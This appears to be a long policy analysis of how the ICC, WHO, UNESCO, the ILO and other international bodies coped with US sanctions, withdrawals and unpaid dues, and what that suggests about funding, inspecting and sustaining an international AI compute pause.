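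Secretary of State Marco Rubio wants a written guarantee that the International Criminal Court cannot investigate citizens of non-member countries, according to Daily Sabah's *EU backs ICC amid US tensions, says court targets war crimes*. The Jewish Press' *US Sanctions Entire International Criminal Court in The Hague* (2026) quotes him as threatening to dismantle the court "brick by brick".

China and Russia have not helped the court. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November, they declared that the court and similar bodies should not "abuse their jurisdiction", according to Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026). The United States and China could similarly cooperate against a compute pause that began without either of them.

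### Banking, software and staff

The individual sanctions had already disrupted the lives of judges. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told reporters that he booked a hotel in France through the American company Expedia and lost the reservation within hours (Euronews, 2026). In what lawyers call overcompliance, some European banks close sanctioned people's accounts because they fear for their business in the United States, even though American law does not bind the banks (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

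The court has tried to make itself harder to disrupt. The Asser Institute's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026) cites a court official who said that more than 90 percent of the court's work depended directly or indirectly on American companies at the beginning of 2025. The court has since replaced Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source alternative, and has paid its staff months in advance. In September, before the United States sanctioned the whole court, its deputy prosecutor said these preparations had buffered it, according to The Straits Times' *ICC deputy prosecutor says court insulated against US sanctions*.

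Banking has been harder to replace. On 4 December the court's registrar, Osvaldo Zavala Giler, told members that some banks were refusing its payments because they considered the risk too high, even where no law required them to refuse. He asked for a banking solution backed by governments, according to ABC Color's *La CPI pide una "solución bancaria soberana" ante rechazo por bancos* (2026). The court had received more than 95 percent of its members' dues for 2026, in many cases early.

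The registrar's request resembles INSTEX, but a state-backed bank for the court would have an easier job. It would only need to collect dues from governments and pay salaries and bills, without having to match exports to imports. A central bank could handle the court's proposed 2027 budget of €195.3 million, and it would risk far less in the American market than a commercial bank would. The staff would still need ordinary banks willing to accept their salaries.

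### How far the members have gone to protect the court

Eight members, including Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, issued a joint statement regretting the sanctions. South Korea, a member with a large part in the chip supply chain, did not join it. The members moved their 2026 meeting from New York to The Hague so that sanctioned officials could attend.

The EU has not used the blocking statute for the court. Nearly 60 members of the European Parliament want it to, but Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said in October that the EU would have only "one chance" with the statute and had to get it right, according to UNN's *Kallas paused the confrontation with Trump over U.S. sanctions*. In November she called the statute a last resort.

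Duval argues that the statute could work better than it did for Iran, because companies that supply the court with meals or electricity have much less American business to lose than banks do. James Patrick Sexton, a sanctions researcher at the Asser Institute, expects that most EU companies would still choose an EU fine over losing access to the American financial system. Both are probably right about the companies they have in mind. The statute would be least effective with banks, which the court can't replace, and most effective with suppliers it could replace anyway, such as caterers.

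Some members are considering concessions. Arab News' *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* reports that one idea is to exempt soldiers on international missions, including Americans, from prosecution, though diplomats said there were no concrete plans to amend the Rome Statute. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands urges ICC member states to unite against US sanctions* (2026) reports that on 3 December the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, urged all 125 members to defend the court and prepare measures to keep it running. The Dutch parliament has also written to urge the US Congress to rethink the MATCH Act because of ASML's exports to China, so the Netherlands has to decide how many disputes with the United States it can handle at once.

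The temporary license makes it too early to judge how well the court can withstand the sanctions. That will become clearer if Washington lets the license expire in April 2027.

### What chip and cloud companies would do

If Washington opposed a compute pause, it could sanction the inspectorate as it did the court. It might then punish ASML for giving inspectors its maintenance records, and TSMC for reporting where its chips went. TSMC earned about three-quarters of its revenue from North American customers in 2025, so it has more to lose than Total had. The largest cloud companies are American, so Washington could forbid them to cooperate with inspectors, even at their data centers in Europe.

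Washington would find it harder to make companies break an export ban than to make them stop trading with Iran. In the Iran case, European governments wanted companies to trade and had no good way to make them. In a pause, governments would want to stop companies from shipping something, and they already have export licenses, customs officers and prosecutors to do that. An ASML extreme ultraviolet machine weighs more than 150 tonnes, so the company can't ship one to Arizona secretly. Companies would therefore probably obey their own governments on shipments, and Washington would have to put pressure on those governments instead.

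In July 2026 the State Department threatened to use American military protection and police cooperation as leverage over members of the International Criminal Court, according to the Zoryan Institute's *Rubio's threat to dismantle the International Criminal Court is doomed to fail*. Washington would presumably press harder over a pause that threatened its AI industry.

Buterin's scheme would be especially vulnerable to sanctions, because a signing body that missed a single week would stop every compliant machine, while the court can keep operating through a late payroll or a few days without email. Before the scheme began, each signer would need its own software, secure computers and bank accounts, none of them dependent on American suppliers, and enough staff willing to keep working under sanctions.

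## The World Health Organization after the United States left

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, lost its largest donor, the United States, in January 2025. It cut its budget and about a quarter of its staff, but the remaining members raised their dues and adopted a new treaty on pandemics. The United States has sanctioned the International Criminal Court but not WHO, so WHO's troubles come mostly from losing one member's money, staff and data.

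### A year's notice and no money

Trump signed the order to leave on 20 January 2025, and the United States gave formal notice two days later. It considers its exit complete as of 22 January 2026. The US health department (HHS) blames WHO's handling of the COVID-19 pandemic, its refusal to reform and its lack of independence. WHO (2026) replied that the decision makes the United States and the world less safe.

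Trump had also given notice in 2020, but President Biden cancelled it before the one-year notice period ended. The notice period mattered that time because an election fell within it. In 2025 it did little for WHO, because the United States immediately stopped paying dues and voluntary contributions. The MIRI draft for a compute pause also requires twelve months' notice, but a government could comply with that clause and still stop funding the inspectors on the day it gave notice.

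WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause. Before the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the country's right to leave on one year's notice, provided it met its financial obligations for the current fiscal year. Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* (2026) quotes the chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, who said in 1947 that the payment was required "so that we do not abruptly upset their financial arrangements". The other members accepted the reservation, and no other country has such a right.

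The United States has not paid its dues for 2024 or 2025, and published figures for the debt differ by a factor of two. Just Security and an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) give about $133 million. Fletcher (2026), in *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO*, gives $260.6 million, and CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* gives $278 million. Most of the difference is probably due to currency, because WHO bills its larger contributors half in dollars and half in Swiss francs, and the $65 million a year that Just Security counts is half of Fletcher's $130.3 million. The highest figure may reflect the franc's rise against the dollar in 2025.

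The State Department denies that the law makes payment a condition of leaving, according to RNZ (2026). A government that would not pay about $260 million to leave on agreed terms is unlikely to give up its large AI clusters, as the MIRI draft would require.

### Countries that left but still belong

WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told members in January 2026 that they did not have to accept the American exit until the United States paid. The Executive Board avoided the question in February. Israel was the only one of its 34 members to comment on the exit, according to Ahram Online's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026).

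In May the World Health Assembly, in which all members vote, agreed without debate to suspend the United States' voting rights from May 2027 if about $280 million remains unpaid. Gian Luca Burci, WHO's former chief lawyer, interprets this as a decision that the United States is still a member, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* (2026).

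A member can lose its vote once it owes as much as its dues for the previous two years. Iran owed $3.3 million and paid enough before the assembly to keep its vote. Losing a vote means little to the United States, which has already withdrawn its delegates, and the penalty will take effect 28 months after American payments stopped. A compute pause could not wait that long, so the MIRI draft would need a rule that cancels a country's veto on the governing council as soon as that country stops complying.

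Argentina tried to leave as well. Its letter reached the UN on 17 March 2025 and was to take effect a year later, according to BSS's *WHO members note Argentina's withdrawal letter* (2026). Argentina had no special right to withdraw, so it relied on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which it reads as allowing a country to leave a treaty that has no exit clause if it gives reasonable notice. Think Global Health (2026) reports that Tedros rejected this argument but the Executive Board backed Argentina.

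The assembly then settled on a compromise between Paraguay, which wanted to recognize Argentina's exit, and a group led by Norway, which did not. It took note of Argentina's letter and decided that "no further action at this stage is desirable" (WHO, *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*). *Making Argentina Less Safe* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026) says the assembly formally acknowledged the withdrawal. *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal From WHO* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports the opposite, which fits the decision's wording better. Argentina is staying in WHO's regional body for the Americas, according to Health Policy Watch.

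WHO has faced this ambiguity before. When the Soviet Union and six allied governments announced in 1949 and 1950 that they were leaving, it refused to accept their departure and listed them as inactive members. All had returned by 1956, after paying a fraction of what they owed.

Letting members return easily makes sense for a health agency, because a member does limited damage while it is away and brings back money and data. A pause regime that did the same would reward leaving, because a country could build more powerful AI for a few years, then return for a token fee and keep what it had built.

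### Who replaced the American money

HHS says that the United States paid an average of $111 million a year in dues and about $570 million in voluntary contributions. Polskie Radio reports that the United States contributed over $1.2 billion in 2022 and 2023, roughly 18 percent of WHO's budget, compared with $156 million from China. The table compares the annual loss with the two largest announced replacements.

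| Source | Million dollars a year |
|---|---|
| American dues (average before the exit) | 111 |
| American voluntary contributions (average before the exit) | 570 |
| Higher dues from 2026 | 90 |
| China's pledge, if it pays in equal parts | 100 |

Together the replacements would cover 28 percent of the loss, and the higher dues alone would cover 13 percent. Members approved the 20 percent rise in dues in May 2025, with the United States absent. The rise followed a 2022 agreement that dues should make up half of WHO's core budget by 2030–31, according to BusinessDay. Without that agreement, WHO would have had to start debating dues during the crisis.

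In May 2025, China promised the WHO $500 million over five years. *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign reports, reports no record of any payment seventeen months later. China may have paid something without announcing it. But The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) reports that Chinese voluntary contributions remained low in 2025, although China had become the largest payer of dues.

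At the end of 2025, about $184 million of that year's dues was unpaid, and the United States owed three-quarters of it, according to Think Global Health (2026). Another 46 members had not paid in full.

Members therefore closed much of the gap by planning to spend less. They cut the core budget for 2026–27 by 21 percent, from a planned $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. The 21 percent figure overstates the drop in spending, because the $5.3 billion budget never took effect. Devex's *What you need to know about WHO’s 2026-2027 budget proposal* compared a nearly final version of the new budget with the previous budget of $4.97 billion and found a cut of 14 percent before inflation.

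WHO still had to find the money for the smaller budget. In early 2025 it was short by more than $1.8 billion, or about 43 percent (Devex, *WHO grapples with deepening funding shortfall*). The gap was $1 billion by November (RTHK, *WHO 'still needs another US$1 billion' for next budget*, 2025). By May 2026 it was $420 million, or 10 percent (Sassmannshausen, *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts*, 2026), although the European Union's speaker put it at 15 percent. WHO raises money for emergencies separately, and that budget was short by another $553 million.

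The total also includes money that WHO cannot spend freely. Think Global Health reports that only 8 percent of the voluntary money that supported WHO's programs in 2025 was fully flexible or tied only to a broad theme. Donors had assigned the rest to particular projects. In March 2025 WHO expected to raise 96 percent of its core budget for 2024–25, yet it could not pay for all its existing posts, according to WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025).

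An inspectorate for a compute pause would be especially vulnerable to this, because a donor that chose what its money paid for could fund only inspections of its rivals. The inspectorate would need to rely on dues, with a limit on any one member's share. If a member that pays a share *s* of the budget leaves, the others must raise their payments by a fraction *s*/(1 − *s*) to keep the budget the same. If the member paid 18 percent, the others must pay 22 percent more. If the United States and China each paid half and one left, the other would have to pay twice as much.

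### Staff, programs and influenza

WHO had 9,401 employees at the start of 2025 and 8,569 at the end. Sassmannshausen reports that by 13 March 2026 it had recorded 2,507 departures worldwide and abolished 1,232 of the posts those people had held. Headquarters shrank from 67 departments to 36.

Some of WHO's work moved elsewhere and some stopped. According to Think Global Health, WHO gave up direct scientific leadership of certain clinical trials on tuberculosis and newborn health. It left parts of its work on reproductive health in humanitarian crises to two other UN agencies, and moved some disease surveillance to Germany. WHO presents several of these changes as a better division of labor, and a few may be, but it had to make cuts that year and probably would have preferred to keep more of the work than it acknowledges.

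WHO also kept responding to crises. UN News (2026) reports that it dealt with 66 emergencies in 88 countries in 2025, but that reduced staffing slowed its programs and limited its technical support. It faced a harder test in May 2026, when it declared an international emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda. Its fund for the first days of an outbreak held less than $20 million, against a target of $100 million. The United States and other Western governments had also cut their direct aid to African countries, so the effect of WHO's losses would be hard to separate from that of those cuts.

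The loss of American laboratories and data is harder to measure than the loss of money. HHS says that the United States has recalled its staff from WHO offices, left its technical working groups, and suspended or ended hundreds of joint activities. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs one of the few laboratories that analyze influenza samples from around the world for WHO, which uses the results to recommend strains for each season's vaccine. CDC scientists still took part in that work in 2025, after the United States gave notice of its withdrawal. Fletcher reports that a senior health official said such limited involvement might continue in 2026.

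WHO and the United States would both lose if they ended all cooperation on influenza, because WHO needs the American laboratory and American vaccine makers need to know which strains are spreading abroad. Washington has tried to replace WHO's information through its own agreements, and by January 2026 it had signed about 15 health deals, mostly with African countries, worth an estimated $16 billion. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law at Georgetown University, doubts that these deals will produce the same data. In the Associated Press report, he asked whether countries on which Trump had imposed large tariffs would send the United States their information.

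### The pandemic agreement and its missing annex

The assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, four months after the American notice. In committee, 124 countries voted for it, none voted against and 11 abstained. The agreement is meant to prevent a repeat of the COVID-19 pandemic, when rich countries bought most of the early vaccines. It takes effect once any 60 countries ratify it, so no great power can block it by staying out.

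The WHO Pandemic Agreement has still not opened for signature, because members must first adopt an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the annex, countries that find a dangerous new pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data. In return, participating drug companies would give WHO rapid access to 20 percent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produced during a pandemic, donating at least half of that share. WHO would then distribute these according to need.

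Negotiators missed their first deadline of May 2026 for the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), and another round in November ended without a text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. According to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), formal talks resume in January. In October, the UN General Assembly called on governments to finish the annex.

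The dispute is mostly between countries that expect to supply samples and countries where companies make the vaccines. The African Group wants each state or region to keep control of its pathogen materials and data, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*. A manufacturer would need one agreement with that state or region to use the data and another with WHO to share the benefits. Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026) attributes the deadlock to the competing interests of developing countries, the United States and rich European countries.

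This conflict would probably exist even if the United States had stayed, and American negotiators might have made it worse. But the US withdrawal makes the bargain less attractive to the countries that would supply samples, because several of the largest vaccine makers are American. WHO could sign contracts with those companies directly, but only if the companies volunteered and the US government did not discourage them.

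The agreement is mixed evidence that a pause could work without the United States. A large group of countries agreed on a text without it, even while WHO was laying off staff. They have found it much harder to settle who gives what to whom, and a pause would raise the same question immediately. Countries with chip factories would give up far more than countries without them, and would probably want compensation before they signed.

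### Health rules that apply unless a country objects

The United States also rejected changes to the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on how countries report and respond to outbreaks. The assembly adopted the changes in June 2024. They added a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and required each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the rules. The changes took effect for most members in September 2025, two months after the United States rejected them.

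The rejection changed little for other countries. Under WHO's constitution, new health regulations bind every member that does not object in time, and an objection exempts only the country that makes it. If the United States is still a member, as WHO maintains, it must report serious outbreaks under the older version of the rules, but the American government's view that it has left makes that duty doubtful in practice. In the next pandemic, WHO could declare the new level of alert even if the United States did not accept that it had any legal meaning.

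A compute pause could use the same method to update its limits. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations would have to fall to about 3 × 10^23 after a year to stay equally strict. Waiting for every parliament to ratify each change would take too long. Under a rule like WHO's, the lower ceiling would apply to every member that did not object. But the United States or China could object and keep the old ceiling, which would do far more harm than an exemption from health rules.

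### What a body that signs for chips would need

A signing body would be much easier to fund than WHO. Each of the three bodies in Buterin's scheme would issue only one signature a week, and its money would go toward guarding the secret key and employing people whom governments trust. If each body had 200 staff at $250,000 a year each, including overheads, all three would cost $150 million a year. That is a guess, but it is only 7 percent of WHO's core annual budget. If the United States had been paying 22 percent and left, the others would have to find $33 million a year, so a reserve equal to one year's costs would cover the gap for more than four years. Such a reserve would be essential, because a signing body cannot save money by issuing fewer signatures.

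ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses, already does something similar. It guards a master key for the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and volunteers from several countries help to use the key at ceremonies about four times a year. A signing body for chips could copy this procedure but should choose other locations, because both sites that hold ICANN's key are in the United States.

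Inspectors would be more expensive. Their work is closer to WHO's, which depends on staff in many countries and on governments that let them in.

WHO needs a steady flow of samples and reports from nearly every member to do its ordinary work. A signing body could issue its weekly signature without any data from members, but would need good evidence about the most capable AI systems to decide when to stop. A few American companies hold most of that evidence.

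If the United States left WHO's influenza network entirely, WHO would still have laboratories in Britain, Australia, Japan and China. Signers of a compute pause could partly make up for the loss of American cooperation by testing the models that American companies sell to the public. But they would learn nothing about unreleased models, which are the ones most likely to justify a pause.

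## UNESCO and the International Labour Organization: repeated exits and lost dues

The United States left UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, in 1984 and 2018, rejoined both times, and will leave again on 31 December 2026. It also left the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for workers' rights, in 1977 and rejoined in 1980. Both agencies still exist, but their survival alone is weak evidence that a compute pause would work without the United States, because an organization can survive without doing its work, or do its work without achieving its purpose.

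### UNESCO's losses since 1984

| Period without American money | Main American complaint | American share of dues | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–2003 | Mismanagement, hostility to the West | 25 percent | Return under George W. Bush |
| 2011–2018 | Palestine's admission | 22 percent, unpaid while still a member | Exit under Trump |
| 2019–2023 | Unpaid dues, alleged anti-Israel bias | None, as a non-member | Return under Biden |
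| From 2027 | Palestine's membership, "divisive" causes | 22 percent | |

The Reagan administration also objected to plans for a "new information order", which it thought would help governments control the press. Britain, which paid about 5 percent of the dues, and Singapore followed the United States out at the end of 1985. With about 30 percent of the money gone, the remaining members would have had to pay over 40 percent more to maintain the budget. UNESCO cut programs and hundreds of posts instead.

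UNESCO changed what the departing countries had complained about. It got a new director-general in 1987, dropped the information plans in 1989 and reformed its management. Britain returned in 1997 and the United States in 2003. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) attributes the American return partly to the Bush administration's search for international support for the Iraq war. The exit may have led to the reforms, but the reforms alone did not bring the United States back.

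UNESCO lost its American dues in 2011 because US laws from 1990 and 1994 bar funding for UN bodies that admit Palestine as a full member before it has internationally recognized statehood. When UNESCO's members admitted Palestine that October, by 107 votes to 14, the Obama administration had to stop paying, although it wanted to stay in UNESCO and asked Congress for a waiver. UNESCO raised about $75 million in emergency gifts. For 2014–15 its members approved a budget of $653 million but planned to spend only $507 million. The 22 percent difference matched the American share, so the other members had not raised their own dues to fill the gap. The United States lost its vote in 2013 after two years of not paying, and it still didn't pay.

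The same laws could force an American president who supported a compute pause to stop funding its inspectors if they worked for a UN agency that admitted Palestine as a member. The pause's founders could probably avoid this by setting up the inspectorate outside the UN.

The American exit in 2018, alongside Israel's, cost UNESCO little because it had already gone seven years without American money. UNESCO also sought more gifts from governments and private donors. *Here We Go Again* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2025) reports that the American share of its total budget had fallen to 8 percent by 2025, compared with as much as 40 percent at some humanitarian agencies. According to an AFP report carried by Aletihad, UNESCO said the next exit would have a limited financial impact. The 8 percent figure slightly understates the likely effect, because the total budget includes gifts that donors have tied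 to particular projects. The United States still owes 22 percent of the dues, which UNESCO can spend more freely.

### What China gained

By 2020, China was the largest contributor to UNESCO's regular budget. It also gave more in voluntary contributions, including for education projects in Africa run with Chinese institutions. Cottiero and Haggard argue that American disengagement enabled China's growing influence, and these payments support their argument.

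Some of their other examples are weaker because the United States was a UNESCO member at the time. In 2017, when it was still a member but had no vote, UNESCO listed Hoh Xil, a plateau in western China, as a heritage site despite protests from Tibetan activists, who feared the Chinese government would move nomads off the land. In February 2025, when the United States was a full member again, a Uyghur linguist who had criticized China lost his place on the speaker list for a UNESCO conference.

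China's influence also helped bring the United States back. Congress allowed funding again in late 2022 so that American officials could counter China inside UNESCO. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, the Biden administration wanted to help set global standards and saw improvements in UNESCO's management and finances. Palestine remained a member. Two years after the return, the Trump administration announced the latest exit. The White House complained of "pro-China bias", among other things.

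If a compute pause regime lost American dues, China could likewise become its largest funder. Other governments would then have more reason to doubt the inspectors' reports on Chinese data centers, even if the inspectors were honest.

UNESCO kept functioning throughout. In 2021, while the United States was absent, its members adopted guidelines on the ethics of AI. This is evidence that UNESCO could still produce an agreement, but the guidelines are voluntary, so they are hardly any evidence that it changed how companies build AI.

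### The ILO: an exit with stated conditions

The American exit from the ILO was closer to a negotiation. The ILO requires two years' notice, and the United States gave it in November 1975. The letter said that the United States "does not desire to leave the ILO", as President Carter (1977), in *International Labor Organization Statement by the President*, recalled. The Spectator (1978) lists four complaints:

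- The ILO held its members to different standards.
- It accused member states without proper evidence.
- Many worker and employer delegates were no longer independent of their governments.
- Its debates strayed into unrelated political disputes.

The United States gave two years' notice that it would leave the ILO but did not get the changes it wanted. In November 1977, President Carter ended American membership and promised to return if the ILO went back to its principles (*International Labor Organization Statement on the Termination of U.S. Membership*, 1977). The United States had paid 25 percent of the budget. The ILO cut $42.3 million from its planned spending for 1978–79 and reduced programs and staff (Beigbeder, *The United States' Withdrawal from the International Labour Organisation*, 1979). It had planned to spend about $169 million, so the cut was as large as the whole American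 share.

In February 1980 a cabinet-level committee that included representatives of labor and business told Carter that the ILO had moderated its political positions (Christian Science Monitor, *US decides to rejoin world labor organization*, 1980), and he decided to rejoin. The ILO's finances also recovered. Its budget for 1984–85 was $254.7 million, with the United States again paying a quarter, according to GAO's *Sustaining Improved U.S. Participation in the International Labor Organization Requires New Approaches* (1984). Adjusted for American inflation, that was about what the ILO had planned to spend in 1978–79.

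The order of events suggests that losing American dues persuaded the ILO's members more than the threat of losing them had. But the American government was judging the results of its own policy. It also had another motive to return, because Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan weeks earlier and the ILO was a useful place to criticize the Soviet Union.

The ILO could meet the American demands and still be a labor organization. But if the United States left a compute pause to get higher training limits, the other members could satisfy it only by weakening the pause. They would also have less time to bargain, because a country that left a pause might catch up with the leader in less than half the 27 months that the United States spent outside the ILO.

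### Members that stay but don't pay

The United States is still a member of the UN itself and must pay 22 percent of its regular budget, which covers the UN's core work but not peacekeeping or most of the cost of its aid agencies. China must pay 20 percent. The UN ended 2025 with a record $1.6 billion in unpaid dues. In May 2026 it had only enough cash to meet its obligations until mid-August, according to the United Nations' *Amid Record High Arrears, UN Struggling to Survive as Organization* (2026).

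A budget rule made the shortage worse. At the end of each budget period, the UN had to credit unspent money against its members' future dues, even if the money was unspent because members had never paid it. Suppose the budget is $100 and a member that owes 22 percent pays nothing. The UN collects and spends $78, then credits the missing $22 to its members and bills them only $78 for the next year. If the same member again pays nothing, the UN collects 78 percent of $78, or about $61, and in the third year about $47. The real decline was slower because members pay some of their debts late. Even so, a group of developing countries warned in May that the UN might have to return about $1.3 billion in 2027.

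In mid-2026, UN members agreed to stop crediting money that the UN had never collected, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN's Chronic Liquidity Crisis* (2026). The founders of a compute pause could include the same rule in their budget rules from the start.

The United States paid $725 million toward the UN regular budget in September 2026, slightly less than one year's dues. By October, members' unpaid regular dues had fallen to $1.46 billion, from $1.87 billion a year earlier. Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026) reports that, according to India's delegate, one member state owed more than 90 percent of the total. The United States still owes over $4 billion when peacekeeping is included. China also pays late. It told other members in May that it had a record of paying in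 full, but The Hitavada's *UN risks going broke by Aug end* (2026) reports that in July it still owed about $430 million for the year.

American officials present the UN's cuts as a success. Jeff Bartos, an American ambassador to the UN, cited $570 million in savings and 2,900 eliminated posts in an interview with Lachter (2026), *Jeff Bartos says UN reform is no longer an 'oxymoron'*. The total budget fell by less than half of those savings, from $3.72 billion in 2025 to $3.45 billion in 2026 (IISD, *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*), so some of the savings must have gone to other costs, or members restored part of the money. Posts fell by almost 19 percent, but the budget fell by only 7 percent.

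Agencies that depend on donations can lose money faster. The United States gave the UN refugee agency over $800 million in 2025, nearly a quarter of its income, and about $110 million in 2026. Arab News' *UN refugee agency scales back posts and budget for 2027, documents show* (2026) reports that the agency's budgeted posts will fall from 16,126 in 2025 to 8,540 in 2027. The agency says many of the posts were never filled, so the real reduction is smaller, but it has still cut thousands of jobs and reduced aid to refugees.

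The Trump administration also considered cutting ties with the UN refugee agency after a dispute over its deputy head. The UN had chosen an American career diplomat over Washington's candidate, according to sources in The Straits Times' *Diplomatic efforts seek to avert Trump split with UN refugee agency* (2026). A compute pause regime would face the same pressure whenever it appointed a chief inspector or the head of a signing body.

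### The January 2026 order

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop participating in and funding 66 bodies, including the UN climate convention. *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (White House, 2026) lists 31 that belong to the UN and 35 that do not. The United States had already given notice to UNESCO and the World Health Organization, so leaving them required no new order.

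The number of bodies on the list makes the withdrawal look larger than it is. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count about 90 formal intergovernmental organizations that the United States belongs to, and find only a handful of them on the list. Many of the other listed bodies are forums, funds or programs. A few, such as the UN University, have no member states, so the United States cannot leave them in the legal sense and can only stop taking part and paying.

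The list does not include the organizations where the United States has the most formal power. It can veto decisions of the UN Security Council, and it has the largest voting share at the World Bank. At UNESCO and the World Health Organization it has one vote, like every other member. An American veto on a pause's governing council, as in the MIRI draft, might therefore make the United States less likely to leave. The veto would also let an American government that had lost interest in the pause obstruct it without leaving.

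### What happens to organizations after a withdrawal

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied several hundred organizations and counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no rising trend. Governments carry out about 10 percent of their threats to leave, and about half of those that do leave come back.

One exit usually does not lead to others, but the risk is greater when a powerful state leaves. The best example is the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in 1996. UNIDO cut staff and reorganized, and Britain and Germany stayed because of those reforms. Britain left in 2012, and eight more countries had left by 2017, including France, Portugal and Denmark. They may have been following Britain or may have shared its complaints. UNIDO still exists, and the United States has never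 returned.

In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) followed 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014, 136 of which died. They estimated the risk that an organization would die in the year after a member announced it was leaving, controlling for factors such as size, region and subject.

| Who announced an exit | Estimated effect on the risk of death | Statistically significant |
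|---|---|---|
| Any member | About 1.6 times as high | No |
| A founding member | About 5 times as high | Yes |
| An economically powerful member | Close to zero risk | Yes, but see below |

The last result is less reassuring for a pause that lost the United States or China than it seems. The estimated coefficient of −37 implies practically no risk, but models of this kind usually produce such an extreme number when no organization in the sample died in the year after such an exit. The result is therefore good evidence that these organizations rarely die quickly, but weak evidence that losing a powerful member helps them. Of the 51 organizations that a powerful state left at some point, five eventually died.

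Whether the state returns seems to matter. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that exits followed by a return were associated with a lower risk of the organization dying. Exits without a return were associated with a higher risk, though that result was only borderline significant. The United States left 12 organizations between 1919 and 2011 and rejoined six, and none of the 12 died. But survival may partly explain the returns, because an organization that was going to survive anyway is easier to rejoin.

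The result for founders fits a compute pause better. The MIRI draft would start with the United States and China, so an exit by either would be a founder's exit. Founders may also leave because an organization is already failing, as Warsaw Pact members did at the end of the Cold War.

These results cover only whether organizations survive, and the researchers define survival loosely. An organization counts as dead only if it has fewer than three members, goes ten years without a full meeting, or closes its secretariat. An inspectorate that met once a decade and carried out no inspections would therefore count as surviving. A coalition of just the United States and China would count as dead from the start because it has only two members. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say future research should measure what organizations produce after a member leaves.

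### When the purpose needs the member

The organizations that dissolved after losing a powerful member resemble a compute pause more than UNESCO does. Several of them were set up to manage trade in a commodity. For example, countries that produced bauxite, the ore of aluminum, founded the International Bauxite Association in 1974. Australia, which mined 30 percent of the world's bauxite, announced in 1991 that it was leaving, and the association dissolved within a few years. Australia's exit was only part of the cause, because members already increasingly disagreed about the association's purpose.

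The International Tin Council tried to keep tin prices stable. When its treaty expired in 1982, the United States and Brazil did not sign the next one. New technology was reducing demand, and producers outside the council were selling more tin, which its members could not prevent. By 1985 the council could no longer hold up the price, and it closed in 1990.

UNESCO can list heritage sites without American help, and the ILO could write labor standards for the countries that remained. But a body that limits supply loses some of its effect whenever a large producer leaves. Judged by share of supply, losing the United States, which has 72 percent of the world's AI compute, would weaken a pause much more than losing Australia weakened the bauxite producers. Losing China, which has about 10 percent, would weaken a pause less than Australia's departure weakened the bauxite producers.
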